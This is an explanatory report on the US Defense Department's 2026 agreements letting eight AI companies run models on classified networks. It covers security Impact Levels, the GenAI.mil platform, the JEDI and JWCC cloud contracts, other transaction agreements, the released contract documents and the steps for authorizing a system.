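# Accrediting multiple competing AI vendors for classified military networks

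## Classified networks, security levels and the companies involved

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to run their artificial intelligence on its classified networks, the closed computer systems on which the military handles secret information. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Until early 2026 the Department had relied on these networks on a single frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models), Anthropic's Claude. It began removing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over whether the company could bar certain military uses.

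In its official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Vendor lock, or lock-in, occurs when leaving a supplier costs a customer more than staying, even if another supplier has a better product. Emil Michael, the under secretary who acts as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC the same day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

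After a new company signs up, a government officer must still accept the security risk in writing before the company's software may run on a classified network. The older term for this decision is "accreditation", and current rules use "authorization".

The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since President Trump signed an executive order in September 2025, although a formal change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). A year later, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the military's AI deployments, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect a technical milestone, and existing AI regulations remain in force until Congress changes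 them.

### Classification, isolated networks and Impact Levels

The United States classifies information by how much harm a leak could do. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Some of the most sensitive material is also divided into compartments that only people on a list can access. The Department must also protect controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or technical data on equipment.

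The Department uses separate networks for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. Everyday work runs on an unclassified network with a guarded connection to the internet. Secret work runs on the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, and Top Secret work runs mostly on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. Both classified networks are isolated, or air-gapped, meaning they have no direct connection to the internet. SIPRNet still reaches bases around the world, and encryption keeps its traffic separate from other traffic. Files enter or leave only through controlled gateways or on inspected physical media.

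An AI company normally runs its commercial chatbot in a data center of its choosing, and users reach it online. On an isolated network, the model and the chips that run it have to be inside that network, where the company cannot reach them from its own offices.

Impact Levels apply to the cloud services (shared, rented computing) that hold the Department's data, rather than to whole networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's communications, set out the levels in a security guide for cloud providers. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the agency merged levels 1 and 3 into neighboring levels. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, and IL5 covers the more sensitive part of it, as well as unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret.

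The guide does not define an IL7 and leaves everything above Secret to other policies, so the label is only semi-official. The Department uses it in its own release, but reporters explain it in slightly different ways. Breaking Defense calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* links it to top secret and other critical information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* links it only to "highly restricted data". IL7 probably means Top Secret, but a company's claim to have reached it is harder for an outsider to check than a claim about IL6.

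An Impact Level applies to the hosting service and its data, not to the model. "ChatGPT at IL5" is shorthand for a copy of ChatGPT inside a service approved to hold IL5 data. The same model can be in daily use at one level and unavailable at the next.

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform

GenAI.mil, a website where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can chat with commercial models, is separate from the classified networks, but much of the public discussion confuses the two. The release of 1 May makes that mistake easy. It is about classified networks, but its only evidence of progress is that GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users in five months, who had written tens of millions of prompts.

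GenAI.mil works at IL5, so it holds sensitive data but nothing classified. The Department launched it in December 2025 for a potential audience of more than three million people, with Google's Gemini as the first model (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined Gemini there only on 31 August. Claude was never added because of the dispute with Anthropic.

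DefenseScoop reported that, of the companies the Pentagon had lined up for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had a model in classified work. In December 2025, the unclassified GenAI.mil website used Gemini and the classified systems used Claude. The two environments therefore had no frontier model in common, and figures for one can't be applied to the other.

The two also differ in how people use the model. GenAI.mil is mainly a place to type questions and upload documents. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that it offered no API access, which lets other programs call a model, and could not work inside an email inbox. The best-known use of a model on classified networks is inside another company's software, where analysts and commanders may hardly notice whose model they are using.

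Andrew Mapes, the second-ranking official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that he wanted to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7 with more models. If that happens, the name will cover both unclassified and classified networks, and readers will need to know the level to tell which kind a model "on GenAI.mil" runs on.

### What the eight companies supply

In the CNBC interview, Michael sorted the eight companies into those with proprietary models, an open-source effort that was new to the Department, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. He did not categorize every firm, and the Department has not published what each agreement covers. The table lists what the companies sell commercially, which is the best available guide.

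| Company | AI models | Cloud hosting | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The GPT models behind ChatGPT | No | No |
| SpaceX | Grok | No | No |
| Reflection | Open models | No | No |
| Google | Gemini | Yes | Designs its own |
| Microsoft | Some of its own; also hosts others' | Yes | Designs some |
| Amazon Web Services | Some of its own; also hosts others' | Yes | Designs some |
| Oracle | Mainly hosts others' | Yes | No |
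| NVIDIA | Some open models | No | Its main business |

SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, is on the list because it took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm and the developer of Grok, in February 2026. Press reports also use the name Starshield AI, after Starshield, SpaceX's brand for government work. Reflection, a young startup backed by NVIDIA, represents the open approach, in which a developer gives customers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so they can run the model on their own machines.

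Only some of the eight suppliers could therefore replace Claude. A unit that lost its model could get another from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX or perhaps Reflection. Oracle could host the replacement, and NVIDIA could supply the chips. A single deployment usually needs all of these layers. For example, a model from OpenAI might run on NVIDIA chips in a Microsoft data center. Competition in one layer does not help a customer who depends on a single supplier in another. The eight suppliers are also not all independent of each other, because NVIDIA and Reflection have an investment tie.

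Having several models is useful for more than insurance. Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems work differently. She also thought that training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, would have to come next for the deals to have any real effect at scale.

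The list of eight companies leaves out integrators, which build other firms' models into the software that soldiers and analysts use. The most important is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence feeds, battlefield maps and command tools. Vincent describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI software, and the Department's leaders have directed that it become a program of record, a status that normally brings its own budget line. The Pentagon got Claude for classified work through Palantir. When it turned away from Anthropic, Maven stayed in use and its users moved to ChatGPT and Grok. People who work in Maven get any of the competing models through Palantir's software.

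### Contract, clearance and authorization

A supplier needs three separate permissions before its model can do classified work, and a different authority grants each.

The contract sets what the Department may buy, the price and the terms of use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025.

A company needs cleared people and premises as well as a contract before it can see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews a firm's ownership, including any foreign stake, and its senior managers before granting a facility clearance. Engineers also need personal clearances. A government office or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor the firm, which cannot apply on its own. This favors companies with a long history of defense work and is one reason a newcomer may prefer to start inside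 an integrator's system.

An authorizing official, the officer responsible for a network's security, must also sign an authorization to operate (ATO) for each system on that network. A commercial cloud service that hosts the system will normally already hold a provisional authorization, an advance approval at a given Impact Level that individual systems can build on. Amazon and Microsoft have run cloud regions for Secret data for years. A provisional authorization shortens the work of approving a model that runs on that cloud, but the system still needs its own signed ATO.

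The May 2026 agreements were at the contract stage or still approaching it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The same article describes the companies' AI as "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization or whether some were on expedited paths towards it. The Pentagon did not reply to its request for more information. DefenseScoop's caution is justified, since a company that is still settling its contract is unlikely to have an authorized system running under it. The official statement that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products also supports this reading.

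OpenAI's experience on the unclassified side gives some idea of how long the gap can be. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that in June 2026 the company expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July. It arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks late and more than a year after OpenAI's first contract with the Pentagon. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that months of security testing preceded the approval. But a classified network is not always slower. Michael said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had left Claude "months ago". If he was right, some users had ChatGPT in Maven before their colleagues could open it on the unclassified website. Authorizations apply to individual systems, and a system that already has an integrator, a host and a waiting user may well be authorized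 first.

The release names the companies that had agreed to take part but not their models. It also gives no date on which any model would become available and no sum of money. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon had not said how much the companies would receive, "if anything".

### Timeline, 2024 to late 2026

Most of the dates for the break with Anthropic come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, and from Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The list includes two courts because the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two different laws.

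- November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announce that defense agencies can use Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment.
- Summer 2025: the Pentagon awards contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens with Gemini.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic refuses the wording.
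- 27 February 2026: Trump orders the government to stop using Anthropic's products.
- Within hours: OpenAI announces its own deal for classified networks, as Scientific American reported.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude it.
- 6 March 2026: the Department's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products out within 180 days.
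- 1 May 2026: the Pentagon announces the eight agreements.
- Late August 2026: a federal district judge in California rules against the government's actions.
- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil.
- 10 September 2026: Michael puts the move away from Claude on classified systems at about 90 percent.
- 25 September 2026: the federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one, in a ruling covered by Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
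- 5 October 2026: the BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that ran as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: the request is still open, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely.
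- 24 November 2026: Vincent reports that the Pentagon will not confirm who runs the Maven program.

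## Contracts with several AI companies at once

The Pentagon moved from one supplier to several in cloud computing a few years before it did so in AI. Four of the eight companies in the May 2026 announcement (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) already held its main cloud contract. That contract has run long enough to produce spending figures and some audit work, so it is better evidence than the AI agreements of how competition among a few approved suppliers works in practice.

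### JEDI, the contract with one winner

In 2018 the Department invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a plan to put much of its data and software into one company's cloud. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over a decade. Officials argued that a single cloud would be easier to secure and would let commands share data more easily. But the losing companies faced up to ten years without the work, which gave them good reason to sue. Oracle went to court in 2018, before the Pentagon had chosen a winner. By July 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were still in the running. Superville and O'Brien (2019) reported in *Lawmakers to Trump* that some members of Congress were pressing the president to delay the award and others were pressing him to leave it alone.

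Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019. Amazon sued the next month, arguing that Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had biased the decision, and in February 2020 a judge ordered the Pentagon to stop work while the case went on. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), published two months later, found the choice of a single supplier reasonable, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication that summarized the 313-page report. The inspector general also found that the Department had wrongly given Amazon proprietary information belonging to Microsoft. He could not reach a firm conclusion about White House pressure because the Pentagon's lawyers had told witnesses not to answer questions about it.

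The Pentagon chose Microsoft again for the JEDI cloud contract in September 2020, and Amazon continued its lawsuit. In July 2021, three years after the call for bids and with no JEDI cloud in use, the Pentagon cancelled the contract. It said the contract no longer met its needs.

Litigation ended JEDI, and no auditor had ruled against using a single supplier. The Department split the cloud work mainly because it could not get an award to one company through the courts, and less to protect itself against a supplier's failure or refusal. This limits how far the cloud case supports using several AI vendors.

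### JWCC, the contract with four

The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* (Demarest, 2022) reported the award in December 2022. The four companies share a $9 billion ceiling and can supply cloud services for unclassified, secret and top-secret data. Copp and O'Brien (2022) traced the new arrangement to the legal fight that had made the military start over.

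JWCC is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets the general terms and leaves the amounts for later. Holding one gives a company little more than the right to bid. When a unit needs cloud services, it describes the work to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract. The four companies then compete for that task order, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Officials Detail Competitive Task Order Process For New JWCC Cloud Contract* (2022). The Department of Defense pays only for what it orders. It also deals directly with the cloud companies, whereas many units previously went through resellers. John Sherman, then the Department's chief information officer, stressed this change in a Department account of the award.

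The contracts ran for three years with two option years, and officials said from the start that they would not add a fifth company during that time, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors' Revenue*.

JWCC has brought commercial clouds into classified work. By 2026 DISA had placed more than 200 task orders, and Alee Long, who runs the program, told a conference that most of the workload was at IL5 and IL6, with services available up to Top Secret (AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026)). Orders now take an average of 45 business days, or about nine weeks, which is quick for defense procurement but slower than the "30 days or less" that the acting chief information officer, Leslie Beavers, described when orders first passed $1 billion (GovCIO Media's *Acting DOD CIO*).

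The evidence on competition is weaker. By September 2026, almost four years into JWCC, a contract with four equal members, the Department had obligated, or legally committed, about $1 billion. Amazon had $564 million of it, or 55 percent, and Microsoft $291 million, or 28 percent, according to *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (Washington Technology, 2026). Google and Oracle shared the remaining 17 percent. This imbalance doesn't prove that the bidding was unfair, because Amazon and Microsoft were years ahead of the other two in hosting secret data, and users tend to stay with the provider that already holds their data.

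In 2026 Amazon won a $398 million order from the Missile Defense Agency for two and a half years of work. Four companies were entitled to compete, but OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists only one bidder. The award notice gives no reason why the other three did not bid. They may have had nothing suitable to offer or thought they could not win.

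Officials have been ambivalent about competing every order. Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, then DISA's director, hoped that the next contract would add more providers and also "potentially have an option of not having task orders competed" (ExecutiveGov). The Navy has given orders to all four companies through one central office, which its announcement describes as a way for units to get cloud services faster (Department of the Navy). Units can choose among suppliers without holding a new competition each time, but they give up the price pressure of competition.

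Auditors have not yet reported whether JWCC's competition works. In January 2026 the inspector general opened an audit of sole-source (noncompetitive) cloud awards, as a Senate report had required (DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026)). The office appears to have published no findings so far. The closest assessment is GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), a study of 24 agencies, including the Department, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials at 11 of the 24 said that using several cloud vendors had created new technical difficulties, such as getting the vendors' systems to work together. Officials at 15 had trouble finding authorized cloud services. GAO left out what agencies pay for cloud services because the government's spending data were too imprecise to total, so it is hard to know whether competition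 has lowered prices.

In 2025, a Pentagon official put the value of JWCC task orders at $2.7 billion, according to MeriTalk (2025), but more than a year later Washington Technology reported $1 billion in obligations. The larger figure probably includes later years of work that the orders allow but that have not yet been funded, and public databases may also miss some classified orders.

The successor, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, is out for bids. Its first part, Core, is for the largest cloud companies and has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Offers were due on 6 October 2026. A second contract, Premier, is to cover smaller cloud firms and finished software. DISA expects to invite final bids for it in early 2027 and make awards that summer or autumn. The aim, according to DISA's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026), is a marketplace for every cloud service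 that holds a provisional authorization, so that the Department would no longer have to buy only through the four incumbents. The draft would also require the largest companies to offer AI and machine learning at every classification level, MeriTalk reported. If that requirement stays in, the Department will be able to order some AI models through its cloud contract as well as through its separate agreements with the companies that make them.

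### How an other transaction agreement works

For AI models, the Department took a different route, signing an other transaction agreement with each of four developers in the summer of 2025. The name comes from the law, which lets the Department enter into transactions "other than" ordinary contracts and grants. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (2023) authorizes these agreements for prototypes.

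A project must first qualify as a prototype. The legal definition covers pilots and new military uses of commercial technology as well as first working copies of new machines, so a widely used chatbot can qualify if the Pentagon is trying it on a new task.

The company must qualify too, usually by having a "nontraditional defense contractor" take a significant part in the work. A firm counts as nontraditional if, for at least a year, it has had no defense contract subject to the full cost accounting standards, the detailed rules on how contractors charge expenses to the government. Very large companies that sell mainly commercial products can meet this test. Microsoft built augmented-reality goggles for the Army under an other transaction agreement with a $22 billion ceiling. Other ways to qualify include a project in which the company or other outside parties pay at least a third of the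 cost.

Next, the Department publishes a call for proposals and selects from the responses. The law calls for competition "to the maximum extent practicable", a looser standard than the one for ordinary contracts. The government's agreements officer and the company then write the terms together. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying, does not apply, so its standard clauses on intellectual property, cost records, audits and termination are open to negotiation. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the system relies on contracting officials to write whatever terms they think will protect the government. Losing companies also have fewer ways to object, because GAO normally hears protests about contract awards but, with other transactions, generally considers only whether the agency was allowed to use one.

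This form of agreement differs most from an ordinary contract at the production stage. If the Department chose a company competitively for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Department may give that company a production contract without holding another competition. If the production contract would exceed $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives and must notify the congressional defense committees. The notice is due when the official uses the authority, so the committees may learn of a deal only as it takes effect.

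A 2018 dispute shows the limits on follow-on production awards. The Army, acting for US Transportation Command, ran a small prototype project with REAN Cloud and then awarded the firm a production agreement for cloud migration worth up to $950 million. Oracle protested, and GAO sided with it because the prototype agreement had no provision for follow-on production and REAN Cloud had not finished all of the prototype work. The Department cancelled the deal. Agencies have since had good reason to write the follow-on option into the first agreement. OpenAI said its own project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

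While the prototype is running, the two sides can sign a modification to the agreement that extends the end date, adds money or adds deliverables (the things the company must supply). Rivals do not get to bid on the added work.

### The OpenAI agreement in numbers

OpenAI was the first of the four to sign, in June 2025. Its agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, is the easiest to follow in public records. The figures below come from HigherGov, a commercial database of government awards that also reproduces the Department's original announcement.

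| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | $200,000,000 |
| Obligated at signing, June 2025 | $1,999,998 |
| Obligated at signing, as a share of the ceiling | 1 percent |
| Total obligated, in a record last changed on 31 March 2026 | $1,999,999 |
| End date at signing | 15 June 2026 |
| End date after modification | 15 June 2027 |

The ceiling is the most the Department can spend under the agreement, and it does not oblige the Department to spend anything. The obligation is the money the Department has committed. When news reports said that OpenAI "won a $200 million contract", they were citing the ceiling, and the company had a firm claim to about $2 million.

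The gap may not mean much on its own. Agencies often fund a prototype in stages and hold back most of the money until the work shows results. The opening sum also came from the research and testing budget, which suits a trial better than a service with hundreds of thousands of users. The Pentagon also pays for AI in other ways. When CDAO (2025), the office responsible, announced the other three awards, it said that staff could already use commercial models through an Army platform and through systems such as Maven. Money for OpenAI's models could reach the company through a platform or a cloud provider without appearing under this agreement.

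OpenAI signed an amendment on 27 February 2026 that opened classified networks to its models. A month later, the database showed that the agreement's total had risen by one dollar and still listed it as a prototype. The Department withholds some award details for up to 90 days, so larger sums may have appeared later. But if the listing is right, OpenAI moved onto classified networks under the original prototype agreement, and the legal requirement for written findings and notice to Congress on large production deals would not have applied.

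In a little over eight months, OpenAI's agreement with the Department grew from exploring possible uses to covering classified networks. OpenAI's June 2025 announcement gave health care for military families, data on purchasing programs and cyber defense as examples of the work. The Department's own notice was broader, covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains". On 6 February 2026 the two sides signed a document agreeing to a version numbered P00003, the usual federal label for a third modification. Three days later OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, which it said built on the pilot (OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026)). The amendment for classified networks followed on 27 February. No other company had bid against OpenAI for any of the additions.

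### What the released documents contain

Most of what the public knows about the text of the four agreements comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that the news site The Intercept brought with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

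The agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI share much of their wording. Each company promised to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications range from logistics and intelligence to what the documents call warfighting. All four agreements also include plans to repeatedly refine the companies' models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Anthropic signed this language about seven months before it broke with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The two positions can be consistent, because research on autonomous systems covers much more than weapons that fire without human approval. Anthropic's signature shows that it never objected to military work as such.

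Under the agreements, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions. In return, the companies may receive test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and "DoD plans and strategies for future AI adoption". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.

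This exchange is awkward for a system that is supposed to rest on competition, because the four companies learn what the Department intends to buy and help shape those plans, while other companies see none of it. In the JEDI case, the inspector general thought one leak of a rival's information might have given Amazon an unfair advantage. The AI agreements make privileged access routine, but they give it to four rivals at once, which should limit any one company's advantage over the other three.

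The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. The contracts' rationale is that frontier developers know best what the next generation of models will be able to do and can warn the Department before it is caught by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thinks the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race, and she would prefer independent assessors. Both points seem right, since a developer has early knowledge that no outsider can match but also a commercial reason to describe risks in ways that make its product look necessary. Comparing four forecasts helps a little, but the four companies have similar interests and may share blind spots.

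Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The only document in the set on classified deployment is OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, which also has a clause on placing company engineers with military units. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, so the documents don't show whether Google and xAI accepted the same terms.

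It is also unclear whether every page is genuine contract text. The version of P00003 in the release contains a disputed clause on how often OpenAI's models may refuse military requests. The request had asked only for final documents, and nothing in the release was labeled a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said that it was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed agreement does not include it. The Pentagon promised to supply the right document but gave no date. Until the Pentagon supplies it, the date of the February signature is more certain than the text that was signed.

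### Speed and new entrants against competition and disclosure

Speed is the main argument for other transactions. CDAO said its 2025 awards showed that defense buying "can move at the speed of emerging technology". JEDI produced nothing in three years and JWCC took another year and a half to reach an award, whereas OpenAI went from its first agreement to a deal for classified networks in eight months. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI agreements' advantage, since JEDI was far larger and signing a deal does not mean a system is working. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also acknowledged that the February deal was "definitely rushed".

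The second argument is that simpler terms bring in companies that would otherwise avoid defense work. An AI developer with no staff trained in government accounting can sign an other transaction agreement much more easily than a standard contract. GAO agrees that the flexibility may attract such firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, none of them an established defense contractor, are reasonable evidence for this. The May 2026 list is weaker evidence, because six of its eight companies already had JWCC contracts or agreements from 2025. Four held JWCC contracts, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) had 2025 agreements, with Google in both groups. The other two were Reflection and NVIDIA, which is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

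GAO found in 2025 that the Department was not tracking information decision-makers would need to judge whether other transactions were working as intended, so how well they work in general is an open question. Officials also told GAO that they had less oversight of contractors' costs than under standard contracts, and that many projects switch to a standard contract for production for that reason. Hegseth ordered a faster approach to buying software in March 2025, but as of December, GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in spending on such methods.

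The objection about competition concerns work awarded after the first round. HigherGov lists the OpenAI award as competed, though it gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". Each company then had its own agreement with a $200 million ceiling. Under JWCC the Department must normally invite all four contract holders to bid for an order, but under the AI agreements it can expand one company's work without asking the others for a price. The Department can therefore easily keep several suppliers under contract while most of the work goes to one of them.

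Disclosure is also weak. Other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public website for tracking awards, as the researcher Jack Poulson has pointed out. FPDS.gov, an older database that did list them, closed in February 2026, when the government moved its contents to another site. Even someone who knows where to look can have trouble tracing an award. HigherGov lists a second "frontier AI" prototype from July 2025, also worth $200 million, under the name AIQ Phase LLC. It is probably one of the three awards that CDAO announced that month, but the entry lists no parent company, so a search for Anthropic, Google or xAI would miss it.

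In 2021 the Department's inspector general concluded that the Department lacked effective control over how officials awarded and managed other transactions (Williams, 2021, in *Inspector General*). The audit covered deals made through industry consortia. The AI agreements were not made that way, so the findings apply to them only in part.

Some of the secrecy is unavoidable because the work is classified and the companies have trade secrets to protect. But the cloud contracts also involve classified work, and the Department of Defense (2024) has posted one of the four JWCC contracts in its public online reading room, whereas The Intercept had to go to court to see the AI agreements.

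## How a system gets permission to run on a classified network

An other transaction agreement exempts a company from most procurement rules but not from the Department of Defense's security rules. *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the instruction that governs authorization, applies to every system however the Department buys it.

Suppose an AI developer has signed such an agreement, and a military logistics command wants to use its language model to summarize secret reports. The clearances and the authorization are still needed.

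### Clearances for the company and its staff

The logistics command sponsors the developer for a facility clearance and explains what classified information the developer needs to see. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then reviews the developer under the National Industrial Security Program, the rules for companies that handle government secrets. The developer's most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must each hold a personal clearance at the level the developer is seeking. Directors who won't be involved in classified work usually don't need a clearance if the board formally excludes them from it.

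For the ownership review, the developer discloses on a standard form any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of its shares, foreign citizens on its board and substantial income from abroad. A company with foreign investors can still pass. If the stake is small, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner that controls the firm may have to hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens. The review can be a serious obstacle for AI developers because they raise money around the world (OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi). The public seldom learns how the agency resolved a case.

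A cleared company may see classified information, but it needs further approval to store secret documents on its own premises and separate approval to run a computer there that processes them. The counterintelligence agency is the authorizing official for those computers. A developer that wants to adapt its model with secret data in its own building therefore needs authorization from a different official than the one at the logistics command.

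Engineers need security clearances to install or repair the model on a classified network. Normally only US citizens can get these clearances, though a non-citizen with rare skills can occasionally receive limited access up to Secret. Leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so some of the people who know a model best may be unable to work on the classified copy. The developer usually ends up with a separate cleared team.

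### The cloud's provisional authorization

Few AI developers own a data center fit for secret data, so the command will probably run the model in a cloud owned by Amazon, Microsoft or another large provider. That provider must already have met the requirements in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the current edition of the security guide that sets the Impact Levels. If the provider meets them, DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization for the service at a particular level.

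The requirements build on each other. For unclassified data, a provider usually starts with FedRAMP, a government-wide program that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the result. A FedRAMP authorization counts as IL2, and IL4 adds controls specific to the Department. At IL6, the provider must use dedicated infrastructure for classified data. According to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide for providers by the security consultancy Coalfire, a company can either build that infrastructure or put its service on another firm's IL6 cloud. The second option would be much cheaper for an AI developer, but its service would then depend on the other firm's authorization.

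Provisional authorizations apply to particular parts of a provider's business. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, holds IL2 for its ordinary US regions, IL4 and IL5 for a government region called GovCloud, and IL6 for its Secret Region. Permission to run a model in GovCloud does not extend to the Secret Region, even though Amazon operates both.

A system needs a separate approval to join the network. DISA's *Cloud Connection Process Guide* (2015) distinguished the provisional authorization from a "cloud approval to connect", which a military user needed before its traffic could pass through DISA's access point. The procedures have changed since 2015, but a system on the secret network still needs both its own ATO and DISA's approval to connect.

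The office that uses the cloud, which the Department calls the mission owner, also has duties. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) sets them out and lists security controls to include in the contract or service agreement. If the mission owner omits one, the provider may have no obligation to supply it.

A provisional authorization does not give program managers and contractors permission to use the cloud for their own work. Many wrongly believe that it does, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An authorization to operate (ATO) covers a combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission, so the same software needs another ATO when a different group uses it for a different purpose.

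### From preparation to signature

The Risk Management Framework (RMF) has seven steps. Much of the work is choosing and testing controls, which are security requirements such as encrypting stored data or recording who logged in. The system owner, in this case someone at the logistics command, is the official responsible for the system. A common control provider runs protections that many systems share, such as a firewall or the guards at a data center.

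| Step | Main task | Who does the work | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Identify the data, the risks and the system's boundary | System owner and security leaders | Authorizing official sets the boundary |
| Categorize | Rate the harm if the system leaks, corrupts or loses data | System owner and owner of the data | Authorizing official or representative |
| Select | Choose controls and adapt them to the system | System owner and common control provider | Authorizing official or representative |
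| Implement | Put the controls in place and document them | System owner and common control provider | No separate approval |
| Assess | Test the controls and report weaknesses | Control assessor | Authorizing official or representative picks the assessor and approves the test plan |
| Authorize | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | System owner submits the documents | Authorizing official only |
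| Monitor | Track changes and keep testing | Program manager or system owner, with the assessor | Authorizing official keeps or changes the decision |

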